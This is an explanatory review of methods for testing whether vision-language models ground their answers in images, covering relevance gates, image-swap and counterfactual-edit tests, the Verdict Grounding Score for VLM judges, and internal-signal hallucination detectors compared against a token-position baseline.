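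The rise through the layers adds less than one would expect from this design. The final similarity f alone had an AUROC of 82.4% for telling relevant images from unrelated ones, compared with 81.4% for the combined score. When black images were included and a simple screen caught them first, the final similarity from another encoder, SigLIP, did better than TC-LIA's full score (90.8% against 88.0%). Miah and colleagues acknowledge that TC-LIA isn't the best single score.

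CLIP works here even though TripletCLIP was nearly useless at finding errors in captions, perhaps because matching a question to an image is usually a coarser task. CLIP may be able to detect that a kitchen photograph is irrelevant to a question about lungs even if it can't distinguish two bananas from three.

### What the gate's error rates mean

Miah and colleagues tested the gate on their 19,004 pairs of questions and images, only a quarter of which had the right image. TC-LIA alone lowered the 14 VLMs' mirage rates from 57.3–75.0% to 7.5%. It also correctly sorted 83.5% of the pairs into related, unrelated and blank.

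They define the mirage rate as

mirage rate = invalid pairs that get an answer ÷ all pairs

Only three quarters of the pairs are invalid, so the rate can't exceed 75%. The three VLMs at 75.0% expressed doubt about essentially none of the wrong or black images, and Claude Opus 4.8, at 57.3%, failed to express doubt about roughly 76% of them. The gate's rate of 7.5% means that it still lets through 10% of the invalid pairs.

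Those that pass are probably all wrong real images, because a simple contrast screen catches the black ones. It flagged all 4,751 black images, along with 120 real ones that had little contrast, mostly micrographs and scanned documents. If the screen runs first, about 15% of the wrong real images pass the gate. Miah and colleagues propose replacing a missing image with a black one so that the screen also catches failed uploads.

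The gate also rejects many valid questions. Its accuracy is 83.5%, so 16.5% of its decisions are wrong. Invalid pairs that pass account for 7.5 points of that, and nearly all of the remaining 9 must be valid questions that the gate rejected. Valid questions make up only a quarter of the test, so the gate rejects about a third of them.

If a clinic received 10,000 uploads, 500 of them invalid, with the same mix of invalid types as in the test, the gate would let through about 50 invalid uploads and refuse more than 3,000 valid requests. Miah and colleagues also trained classifiers that combine TC-LIA with the VLM's own judgement of the image and other signals. These lowered the mirage rate to 5.9–7.2%, but even the best refused about 19% of valid questions.

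The gate does worst on images that resemble one another. When the wrong image came from the same domain as the right one, TC-LIA's AUROC was above 80% on seven of the ten benchmarks. It was only 62.6% on one set of radiology images, 56.6% on pathology slides, and 49.7% (no better than chance) on the chest X-rays in ReXVQA.

A better encoder might not help detect a chest film from the wrong patient. The question "Is there a pneumothorax?" suits any chest film, so comparing the two can't show that the film is someone else's. A clinic would need to check the patient's name or record number.

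TC-LIA never runs the VLMs, so its mirage rate and accuracy are exactly the same for all 14. It would give a photograph the same score even if a fault prevented the VLM from using any image. A high score is evidence that the image contained relevant visual information, but not that the VLM used that information or, as Miah and colleagues acknowledge, that its answer is correct.

### An answer that passes every check

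Model B calls every banana yellow. Suppose someone shows it a photograph of a yellow banana and asks what colour the banana is. The photograph has plenty of contrast, so it passes the screen for black images. It clearly shows a banana, so TC-LIA should classify it as relevant and allow an answer. Model B replies, "The banana is yellow."

Model B's reply is true, but the model would have given the same reply if the banana in the photograph had been blue. A person who checks the reply against the photograph will find no error to explain or draw a box around. A good sentence-level detector will give the reply a high score, and a good span-level detector will mark nothing.

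## Testing grounding by changing the image

If someone turned the banana blue and asked again, model A would answer "blue" and model B would still answer "yellow". Anyone who can run the same model on images they choose can do this test, even without access to the model's internals.

A checker can also make less specific changes to the image, and each kind tests something different.

| Second run | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
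|---|---|---|
| The same image again | The model's answers vary by chance | The answer is stable |
| The same picture, re-encoded so that pixel values shift slightly but nothing visible changes | The answer is sensitive to details that don't matter | The answer survives harmless changes |
| A blank image, or none | The presence of an image matters | The model ignored the image, or the text was enough on its own |
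| A different image | Some difference between the images matters | The model ignored both images, or both support the same answer |
| The same image with one fact changed | The model probably used that fact | The model did not act on that fact |

Repeating the image gives a baseline called the noise floor. If a model changes its answer for 10% of photographs when it receives them again unchanged, and for 12% when the checker recolours the object in question, then recolouring has had almost no effect.

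### Repeated frames in a driving test

*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercially hosted VLMs in a driving simulator. The models were given a view of the road from above and had to choose whether to stop, slow down, go straight, move left or move right. The test used 144 frames in eight conditions: the real frame, the same frame again, plain grey, random coloured pixels, another frame from the same traffic scenario, a frame from a different scenario, no image at all, and a mirrored frame.

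The table gives the share of frames on which each model's action differed from its action on the real frame.

| Model | Same frame again | Grey image | Frame from another scenario | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2% | 60% | 67% | Uses distance |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 13% | 78% | 52% | Uses distance, coarsely |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 1% | Detects only that there is an image |
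| Kimi-K3 | 79% | 77% | 79% | Inconsistent with itself |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41% | 99% | 58% | Not scorable |

When Kimi-K3 received exactly the same frame twice, it changed its action on 79% of frames, about as often as two random picks from five actions would differ. Without this test, it would have looked grounded. It used all five actions, it changed its action on 77% of frames when grey replaced the road, and its actions carried a little information about the distance to the car ahead.

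De Curtò and colleagues classify Kimi-K3 as a random policy with respect to the image. This may be slightly too strong, because Kimi-K3's mix of actions differed between conditions in a statistical test that allows for random variation. Still, one can infer almost nothing about the frame from a single action. De Curtò and colleagues also caution that the randomness may come from the settings they needed to get usable answers from the model.

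MiniCPM-V-4.5 has the highest possible score on the grey-image test, but it hardly used what the frames showed. It slowed down on 142 of the 144 real frames and stopped whenever it received a grey image, random pixels or no image. It resembles Lewis's light meter because it gives nearly the same response to any picture of a road.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B responded to the road. The median distance to the car ahead was 5 metres when it stopped, 27 metres when it slowed down and 33 metres when it moved left. Cosmos3 also distinguished near from far, but it went straight in 39 of the 81 frames that had an obstacle within 18 metres. Kimi-K2.6 ran out of its token budget on 28% of calls, and its remaining answers were too erratic to classify.

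Mirroring the road showed that even the two grounded models were only partly grounded. If a model moves left because of where the cars are, it should move right when the lanes swap sides. Qwen2.5-VL-72B moved left on 50 real frames. On the mirrored versions it slowed down 25 times, moved left 24 times and stopped once, and it never moved right in any condition. Cosmos3 made no correct swaps in 13 attempts. A simple program that measured distances from the pixels passed the mirror test every time, so the frames contained the necessary information.

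The researchers repeated the whole test half an hour later and reached the same five verdicts. The verdicts may still depend on the prompt. When the researchers added worked examples, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave its most common action in 96% of answers, up from 37%.

A low crash rate would not have shown which models used the camera. In the same simulator, a program that always slowed down crashed in 3% of runs, while a scripted controller that knew the true positions of the other cars crashed in 38%.

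### An unchanged answer after blanking

Qwen2.5-VL-72B stopped every time the image was grey, so blanking the image made no difference on the 57 real frames where it had also stopped. Most of those frames showed a car a few metres ahead, and the model probably did stop because of the car. But a grey image is also a reason to stop, because it shows nothing of the road. An unchanged answer after blanking therefore doesn't establish whether the model used the original image. The answer "yellow" for a yellow banana is ambiguous in the same way, since it could come from the image or from prior knowledge about bananas.

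Ablations in medicine are just as hard to interpret. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) chose 60 multiple-choice questions from an Italian medical exam that explicitly required an image. Four models answered each question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank placeholder.

| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
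|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop in accuracy as the strongest evidence of visual grounding. But they also report that the drop occurred largely because GPT-4o refused to answer without an image. A refusal shows only that GPT-4o detected the blank image, and a model like MiniCPM-V-4.5 could produce the same drop.

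De Curtò and colleagues found a similar effect with one of their models. The model gave unusable replies to 54 of 144 blank frames but to only one of the real frames, which made it look strongly dependent on the image. Among the usable replies, its decisions didn't depend on the image. A checker should therefore count refusals separately from changed answers.

The small drops are ambiguous too. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 2.4 points, or between one and two questions out of 60. It may have ignored the images, or the patient histories may have been detailed enough to answer the questions without them. Felizzi and colleagues add that the models may have seen the exam during training, but they did not test this possibility.

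The models' explanations don't resolve the ambiguity. When GPT-5-mini received a blank image instead of an electrocardiogram, it invented a slow heartbeat in which the upper chambers beat faster than the lower ones, and correctly diagnosed a complete heart block. With the real recording, it reached the same diagnosis and gave similar reasons. In another case, Gemini correctly identified two types of brain MRI from the real images, but from blanks it invented different features and gave the wrong answer. The real images clearly affected that answer, even though they hardly changed Gemini's overall accuracy.

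A blank image isn't always a good substitute for having no image. De Curtò and colleagues separately tested SmolVLM, a small open model. It changed its driving action on only 10% of frames when they replaced the road image with a grey one, but on 90% when they removed the image.

The same ambiguity affects the mirage score and the comparison that Ben-Levi and colleagues use, which they describe as a behavioural proxy.

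### Someone else's image

Replacing an image with a different one separates the effect of the image's content from the effect of having any image at all. *ECG Mirage* (2026) uses this test on VLMs that predict patients' outcomes from health records and electrocardiograms (ECGs). It compares the models' errors in three conditions: with the patient's own ECG, with the ECG of a patient who had a different outcome, and with the records alone.

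Suppose the error rate is 30% with the records alone, 25% with the patient's own ECG and 25% with another patient's. Adding an ECG lowers the error rate by the same amount whichever patient it comes from. *ECG Mirage* calls this pattern ECG confusion. Someone who tested the model only by removing the image would mistake it for successful use of the ECG.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the right ECG improves accuracy when it doesn't. If the error rate is 30% with the records alone, 30% with the right ECG and 40% with the wrong one, the right ECG looks useful only because the wrong one increases the error rate. The content of the ECG affects the predictions in this case, but they are no more accurate with the right ECG than with the records alone.

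Using a blank image rather than a substitute can also change which models appear to depend most on the image. In Khanbayov and Kurban's *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), VLMs scored written solutions to questions about images. Four commercial models changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was the wrong image. Four open models showed the opposite pattern, changing their verdict in 24% of cases with a blank image and 41% with the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest gap, at 90% for blank images and 33% for wrong ones.

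Swapping in a different image is still a coarse test. Two chest X-rays differ in hundreds of ways, so a changed report doesn't show which difference mattered. If both patients have clear lungs, even a model that reads every X-ray perfectly will give the same report twice, so an unchanged report doesn't show that the model ignored the image.

### Three-legged chickens

An edit that reverses the truth of one claim avoids most of these problems. If only the banana's colour changes, the model can't be reacting to a missing image or a different scene. The two versions also have different correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one of them.

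Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built a set of 1,392 images, most of which show something familiar with one altered feature, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. Human reviewers rejected poor or debatable edits. The researchers asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

The test covered five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They identified and counted everything correctly in ordinary versions of the familiar subjects. On the test images, they counted correctly an average of 17% of the time. They were right about only 1% of the three-legged birds and 2.5% of the five-legged mammals. About three quarters of all answers were what common knowledge would suggest.

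The perfect score on ordinary images was therefore poor evidence that the models had counted anything. "Two legs" is correct for an ordinary chicken, so comparing the answer with the photograph would reveal no error, but the models usually gave the same answer when the chicken had three.

The models used the photograph to recognise a chicken. The number of legs they reported depended on which animal the image showed, but not on how many legs it had. Similarly, the answer "yellow" can depend on the kind of fruit in an image but not on its colour.

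The wrong answers don't all come from the language prior. In one task, Vo and colleagues drew grids of dots that followed a regular pattern except in one cell. No model could have learned these grids from the internet, but the models often gave the number the surrounding cells suggested. Removing the background from altered images raised accuracy by 21 points, so the models could detect some of the alterations they had missed. All five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

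Lan and colleagues edited photographs from POPE to hide or replace the object that the question asked about. Every original photograph contained the object, so the correct answer before editing was "yes". LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for 97% of the originals. It still answered "yes" for 87% when black filled the object's exact outline, 71% when a black rectangle covered the object, and 63% when an image editor replaced the object with something unrelated.

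The 87% is hard to interpret because a black shape with the outline of a baseball glove is still some evidence of a glove. Replacing the glove is a clearer test, since the correct answer is then "no", provided that the photograph contains no other glove. The six models that Lan and colleagues tested this way still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases.

The edits often affected a model without changing its answer. The average margin between "yes" and "no" shrank after every kind of edit, including in models that mostly kept answering "yes". A checker with access to token probabilities can detect this weaker influence. For example, a blue banana lowers Model B's confidence in "yellow" without changing its answer.

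### The Verdict Grounding Score

A model that misses an edit may not have used the image at all, or it may have used the image without detecting that change. Khanbayov and Kurban propose a way to distinguish these cases. They study judges, which are VLMs that receive an image and a written solution to a question about it and score the solution. Developers use such scores to filter training data and reward other models during training.

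Suppose the tallest bar in a chart is red and a solution claims it is blue. A good judge should reject the solution. The researchers then edit the chart so that the tallest bar is blue and show it to the judge with the same solution. A judge that uses the colour of the bar should now accept the solution.

The Verdict Grounding Score is

VGS = P(verdict changes after the truth-reversing edit) − P(verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding)

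If a judge changes its verdict on 46% of edited images and 3% of re-encoded ones, its VGS is the difference, 0.43. A judge that ignores images scores 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, but so does one that is always wrong, because its verdicts also change whenever the truth does. VGS therefore measures whether verdicts depend on the image, not whether they are correct.

A judge can get a low VGS even if it uses the image, because it can't respond to an edit it doesn't perceive. If it misreads the new bar as red, its verdict stays the same, just as it would if it had never used the chart. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound. They leave open whether a judge fails to perceive the edit or perceives it and then overrides it with a language prior. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that probes could recover the true colour from models that answered with the usual one,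 which supports the second explanation for some models.

To separate a blind judge from one that misses edits, they add a second measurement on the original image. They give the judge two solutions that differ in one visual claim, one true and one false, and record how often it rates the true one higher. This is the grounded-error detection rate, or GEDR:

GEDR = P(true solution scores higher than false solution, original image)

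A judge that prefers the true solution more often than a blind judge could must be getting information from the image.

### How often a judge misses the edit

With three assumptions, these measurements also give an estimate of how much the judge's reading suffers from the edit.

1. The judge reads one value from the image, such as a colour, and the image affects its verdict only through whether that value matches the claim. Its verdict changes whenever the match changes. Any randomness in the judge stays the same between runs.
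2. The true and false solutions are equally plausible as text, and the judge scores both by the same rule.
3. When the judge misreads the original image, it never happens to read the exact false value that the solution claims.

Let r₁ be the probability that the judge reads the original image correctly, r₂ the probability that it reads the edited image correctly, and h the rate at which its verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding.

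On the original image, only the image can separate the two solutions, so the judge prefers the true one exactly when it reads the bar correctly. Therefore GEDR = r₁. Next, take the false solution. The judge's reading never matches its claim on the original image, by the third assumption. On the edited image, the reading matches whenever the judge reads the bar correctly. The verdict therefore changes with probability r₂, and VGS = r₂ − h. Subtracting gives

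missed-edit rate = r₁ − r₂ = (GEDR − VGS) − h

For example, GPT-4o averaged a GEDR of 0.65 and a VGS of 0.43 in the study. With an invented harmless-change rate of 0.03, the missed-edit rate would be 0.65 − 0.43 − 0.03 = 0.19, and the judge would read 65% of the original images correctly and 46% of the edited ones. GPT-4o's verdicts were less stable than the invented rate implies, and its reported missed-edit rate was 0.13.

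The name "missed-edit rate" is slightly misleading, because it refers to the difference between two success rates. If a judge read only the original correctly in 25% of cases and only the edited version correctly in 6%, the result would still be 0.19. It can also be negative, as it was twice in the study.

The second assumption matters most for familiar objects. A judge that does not use the photograph will rate "the banana is yellow" above "the banana is blue" because yellow bananas are more common, so it would have a perfect GEDR on yellow bananas. For the same reason, GEDR could not show whether a model had counted the legs of an ordinary chicken. The method suits charts better, since nothing in the text suggests whether a bar should be 40 or 60 units tall.

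### Nine judges

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on questions from four benchmarks, for a total of 36 combinations of judge and benchmark. They used 100 charts from ChartQA, 104 items from HallusionBench, 16 bar charts from MathVista and 22 maps from ScienceQA. The table shows each judge's averages over the four benchmarks.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed-edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
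| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, where 16 questions are too few to rule out chance. On ChartQA and HallusionBench, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits whose subject it could otherwise read.

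The researchers looked for false alarms by imagining an auditor who treats any VGS below 0.20 as proof that a judge doesn't use the image. Six combinations had a VGS below 0.20 but a GEDR above 0.5, the most that a blind judge should achieve if the two solutions are equally plausible. In those cases, the auditor would probably reject a judge that does use the image.

The most extreme case is Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on ScienceQA. Each map highlighted one US state, and the question asked for its capital. The judge preferred the true solution on all 22 maps, for a GEDR of 1.00. But when the researchers recoloured the map to make the false solution true, the judge never changed its verdict, so its VGS was 0.00. The harmless-change rate was also 0.00, so the formula gives a missed-edit rate of 1.00.

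Taken literally, that would mean the judge read every original map and missed every edit, but the appendix reports that its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit. The score rarely crossed the threshold between acceptance and rejection, so the yes-or-no verdict concealed the effect. This violates the first assumption and makes the missed-edit rate unreliable here. The case still supports the warning that a VGS of zero doesn't necessarily mean blindness.

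The GEDR of 1.00 is fairly strong evidence of image use. When the researchers ran the five open judges without images, the highest GEDR on these maps was 0.64, above the 0.5 that the second assumption allows, so the text may have contained some clues. But a judge with a 64% chance of getting each map right would get all 22 right only about once in 18,000 attempts.

### Weak points in the method

The formula applies to fewer cases than the 36 combinations suggest. HallusionBench and MathVista use attributes with only two possible values, so a judge that misreads the original always reads the false value, which breaks the third assumption. The text-only results on ScienceQA cast doubt on the second assumption. Only ChartQA has none of these known problems, but the averages in the table include all four benchmarks.

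The edits could also leave visible traces, such as a blurred edge around a bar, and a judge might react to those instead of the new fact. To test this, the researchers applied the same editing tool to an irrelevant part of the image and used that version in place of the harmless re-encoding. For eight judges, VGS changed by an average of 0.025. Some individual changes were larger, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's VGS fell from 0.38 to 0.27 on ChartQA. For Gemini-3.5-Flash, the paper reports a result for this control in one place but says in another that nobody collected the data.

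If judges miss edits because the edits are hard to perceive, larger edits should be easier to catch. The researchers tested this by changing the heights of chart bars by different amounts, and the prediction failed for three of the four judges. The fourth showed a statistically significant rise, but its scores hardly varied. The researchers report this as a null result. So the formula may correctly measure how often judges fail to act on edits, but not explain why they fail.

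They also derived the rule that VGS should not exceed GEDR after seeing the pattern in their data, so they wrote down the prediction for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before running it. The prediction held on all four benchmarks, but on ChartQA the new judge's GEDR was only 0.21, too low to rule out that the judge ignored the charts.

In another test, judges had to select the best solution from a group, and neither VGS nor GEDR reliably predicted how often they chose wrong on visual grounds. VisualPRM-8B, which had the second-highest VGS, picked a visually wrong solution on 42% of the ChartQA questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on only 11% despite its low VGS.

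### From judges to descriptions

A model that writes a description chooses which claims to make, whereas a judge only decides whether to accept a given claim. After an edit turns a red car blue, the second description might mention a different car or leave out the colour. The checker then has to decide whether an omitted claim counts as a changed answer, and has to have the model describe the original image several times to find out how often it leaves out the colour anyway.

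GEDR has no direct counterpart for a finished description either. A checker could show the same model its description alongside a version with a false detail added, and ask which fits the image better. But a model that can spot the false detail when asked may not have used the image when it wrote the original text. A low rate of changed answers could still have the same two causes as a low VGS, so the warning about false alarms still applies.

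Ordinary photographs are also hard to edit well. Khanbayov and Kurban initially included GQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes, and recoloured single objects in its photographs. After seven rounds of improvements, people judged only 70% of the edits valid, and the researchers dropped the benchmark. Some recolourings were too faint to see, and some scenes contained a second, unlabelled object of the same kind. Charts and maps were much easier to edit, and all 50 ChartQA edits that people checked were valid. Adding or removing a pneumothorax on a chest film without leaving other traces would probably be closer in difficulty to editing the photographs.

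An edit tests only one alternative, even if the model describes the edited image correctly. A model that gives the right color when a yellow banana is changed to blue may still call a greenish banana yellow.

### Checking answers as the system runs

The tests so far examine a model before it is used. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion system for heart scans that checks a model's answers during use. The system compares the model's answer to a query with its answers to rephrased, counterfactual and image-free versions of that query. In their evaluation, it reduced the overall mirage rate to zero.

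Such a system has to run the model several times for every question, or four times if it sends one query of each kind. At the prices de Curtò and colleagues paid, going from one call to four would raise the cost of 1,000 decisions from about $0.08 to $0.32 for either of their two grounded models, and from about $9 to $36 for Kimi-K2.6. These prices are for short driving commands, and a medical report would usually cost more. The extra queries can run at the same time as the first, so they need not add much delay.

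Checking every claim in a long report would take far more work. Suppose a report has ten findings, and the checker makes one edited image for each, then runs the model three times on every image, including the original, to measure the noise. That makes 33 runs, and someone also has to produce ten convincing edits. A clinic might reserve this check for a finding that would lead to surgery.

Reducing the mirage rate to zero may also mean withholding many correct answers. Suppose a model reads every chest film perfectly but reports "no pneumothorax" when it receives no image. If 95 of 100 films show no pneumothorax, a system that withholds every answer that stays the same without the image would withhold 95 correct reports and release five.

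## Looking for grounding inside the model

Comparing a model's answers with and without a chest X-ray can't always show whether it used the X-ray. Someone with the model's weights can also examine its internal activity as it writes, such as how much attention goes to the X-ray. Many hallucination detectors use such measurements, and some need only one run of the model.

### Attention, similarity and the logit lens

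A VLM describing a photograph of a kitchen might write, "A banana lies next to the sink." Chen and colleagues tested five detectors that could check the word "banana" using the model's internal signals from the run that produced the description.

Two of the detectors use attention. SVAR (Summed Visual Attention Ratio) adds up the attention from "banana" to all the image tokens across a range of layers, and treats a low total as a sign of hallucination. PAS (Prelim Attention Score) adds up the attention from "banana" to the caption words before it. A high total counts as a sign of hallucination because it leaves less attention for the image.

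Two other methods use similarity. Contextual Lens compares the hidden state of "banana" with the hidden state of every image token and keeps the highest cosine similarity. If even the highest similarity is low, the word may be hallucinated. GLSim averages two similarities, one with the image tokens that best match the word and one with the last token of the prompt, which already contains information from the whole scene.

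The fifth, Internal Confidence, asks whether the word can be predicted from the patches. It relies on a technique called the logit lens. To choose its next word, a language model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from somewhere else, such as an image token in layer 20, to find out which words that state would predict. The detector's score is

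score = 1 − max p(word | image token i, layer l)

where the maximum runs over all image tokens and layers. If the patch that covers the banana gives "banana" a probability of 0.6, and no other image token gives it more, the score is 0.4.

All five detectors measure an association between the word and something inside the model, and that association can exist even when the object isn't in the image. The image tokens for a fruit bowl may predict "banana" fairly well even if the bowl contains only apples.

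### A detector that counts words

Chen and colleagues had six open VLMs describe 5,000 photographs and labeled the objects named in each caption using CHAIR, which compares captions with the image's annotations. They then scored the first mention of every object with the five detectors and with two measures based on token probabilities. As a baseline, they added the object's position in the caption, counted in tokens, which uses neither the image nor the meaning of the words.

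| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Probability of the word | 70.3% |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over possible words | 71.9% |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity to image tokens | 73.2% |
| Internal Confidence | Predictability from image tokens | 76.2% |
| GLSim | Similarity to image tokens and the prompt | 79.5% |
| Token position | Number of tokens before the word | 79.7% |
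| PAS | Attention to earlier caption words | 81.2% |
| SVAR | Attention to image tokens | 81.3% |

Position in the caption beat three of the five internal-signal detectors and came within two points of the best. On the two LLaVA models, position divided by caption length beat all five. The internal signals did better on newer models. On Gemma-4-E4B, GLSim had an AUROC of 80.2%, compared with 72.2% for position.

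An object's position in a caption helps detect hallucinations because VLMs hallucinate more towards the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that captions tend to begin with large, obvious objects and end with small ones that are harder to recognise. A model may also infer later objects from those it has already named, such as a knife after a fork.

Two detectors can have the same accuracy for different reasons, so the researchers tested whether the internal signals depend on position. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and made two versions of the preceding text. One version removed all the earlier sentences, which moved the object to the start. The other replaced them with filler of about the same length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." Both versions remove the earlier content, but only the first changes the object's position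 much.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, deleting the sentences before a word lowered its SVAR hallucination score, and the change in the word's position accounted for about 93% of the fall. For each point the score fell when the sentences were deleted, it fell by only 0.07 points when they were replaced with filler, which keeps the word in the same position. The corresponding figures were 98% for PAS, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence didn't change, because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption.

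We would expect this of attention-based detectors because the attention weights from any one word add up to 1. A word at the start of a caption has few caption words before it, while a word at the end may have a hundred. As the caption gets longer, more of the attention therefore tends to go to the caption and less to the image, whether or not the object named is in the photograph.

### Detectors that work without the image

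In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues kept each caption and its labels but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, then recomputed the scores. A detector that relies on the photograph should do no better than chance on this test.

These results are AUPRCs, or areas under the precision-recall curve. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of objects that are hallucinated, which was 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. AUPRCs are therefore usually lower than AUROCs. On this model, likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, and the two similarity detectors fell to slightly above chance. SVAR and PAS barely changed, even though SVAR is supposed to measure attention to the image and there was nothing in the image to attend to.

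The result depends on the model as well as the detector. SVAR's performance fell on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and PAS's performance fell on InternVL2-8B.

A detector that relies on position in the caption should fail when hallucinations occur early. To produce captions with early hallucinations, the researchers instructed the models to "Describe the least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements of the image first." They compared only objects that appeared in both the new caption and the ordinary one. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance and did worse than the other three internal-signal detectors. The drops were smaller on the three newer models. The request is plausible, since a blind user might want to hear about a small obstacle before the sofa.

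The internal signals also helped with only some hallucinations. The researchers classed a hallucination as language-based if the model still predicted the same object when given the grey image and its own caption up to that object. On this group, the five internal-signal detectors beat likelihood and entropy by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC with LLaVA-1.5-13B. On the remaining hallucinations, which include misreadings of the photograph, the detectors had no clear advantage.

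The photograph can still influence a "language-based" word indirectly, through the earlier part of the caption, which the model wrote with the photograph as input. If the photograph led the model to write "surfer", the model may predict "surfboard" even when given only a grey image, because "surfer" is already in the text.

Combining the detectors still improves on token position alone. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that used only position had an AUPRC of 51%. Adding SVAR and PAS made almost no difference, but adding the other three internal signals raised it to 66%, and adding likelihood and entropy raised it to 71%. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with token position. They tested only objects in captions by fairly small open models, so the size of the effect for other claims, such as colours or radiology findings, is unknown.

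### Support from the image and support from the text

One response to these problems is to measure the image's contribution and the text's contribution separately. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, start from an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

log p(word | image, text) = log p(word | text) + gain from the image

In a caption of a bathroom, "toothbrush" may have a high probability after "a sink and a mirror" even if the image adds nothing to the text (the prompt and the caption so far). Measuring exactly how much the image adds would require a second run without it. VisER instead uses two scores to estimate the contributions of the image and the text from the model's internal states in a single run.

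The first is Visual Evidence:

VE = similarity(word, end of prompt) × g

The similarity is high for any object that suits the scene, including a toothbrush that isn't there. The factor g is meant to correct for this. It depends on the total probability that the logit lens gives the word across all image tokens, and it ranges from 0.5 when that total is zero to nearly 1 when it is large. So even having no visual evidence only halves the score.

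The second is Visual Reliance:

VR = S(image) / [S(image) + S(text)]

S(image) is the word's similarity to the image tokens, with more weight on those that predict the word. S(text) is the word's average similarity to the most closely related words earlier in the caption. The final score is a weighted average of VE and VR. In an invented example, VE has a weight of 0.4. A real sink with VE = 0.60 and VR = 0.60 scores 0.60, while an imaginary toothbrush with VE = 0.55 and VR = 0.45 scores 0.49.

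VisER had an average AUROC of 84.9% across four models on 500 photographs, compared with 81.3% for GLSim, the next best. On a balanced set of real and hallucinated objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisER was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 67.8% for asking the model about each object with a question like "Is there a toothbrush in the image?"

The main comparisons don't include token position, although VR probably depends on it. For a word near the end of a caption, the closest relatives are picked from a larger set of earlier words, so S(text) will tend to be higher and VR lower. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisER reached 86.2%. Chen and colleagues got 83.4% on the same model from position alone, and 84.7% after dividing by caption length. The gap is small, but it is only a rough guide because the two studies used different samples of photographs from the same collection.

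Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested VisER with a blank image, and its AUROC fell from 86.2% to 71.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 83.8% to 61.9% on the 13-billion-parameter version. Shuffling the image patches caused smaller drops. VisER therefore uses the content of the image, unlike SVAR on these models, although some of its accuracy on the 7B model comes from something other than that content.

They also removed the earlier caption words from the calculation, and VR's performance fell to exactly 50%. They cite this as support for their interpretation of VR, but the result follows from the formula. When S(text) is zero, VR is about 1 for every word, so it can't rank them. They do not claim that the scores measure causes.

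### A warning before the first word

The detectors described so far score words the model has already written. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before the model wrote anything. They gave eight VLMs 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks, and a language model judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. For each VLM, they then trained probes to predict that judgment from its internal states before it generated the first token of the answer.

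| State given to the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder, averaged over patches | 69.4% |
| Last image token, final layer of the language model | 68.5% |
| Last token of the question, final layer | 87.3% |

Probes on the last token of the question gave the best results for seven of the eight models, with an AUROC of 93.5% for Gemma-3-12B. The exception was FastVLM-7B, at 61.4%. A service could use such a probe to refuse a risky question, or pass it to a stronger model, before generating an answer.

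Although the probe runs before the model's first word, it reads the final-layer state of the last token, from which the model directly computes that word. About two thirds of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and for those, this state already determines whether the model will say "yes". If a model's mistakes are mostly "yes" answers about absent objects, a probe could do well by detecting that the model is about to say "yes".

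The probe could also learn which questions are difficult. More than a quarter of the 10,000 questions came from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations, and the training and test sets drew on the same six benchmarks. The vision encoder results suggest this, because a state that contains nothing about the question still predicted errors better than chance. A classifier given only the question and the model's first word would show how much of the 87.3% requires more information than that. The main results compare the three kinds of state with one another, but not with such a baseline.

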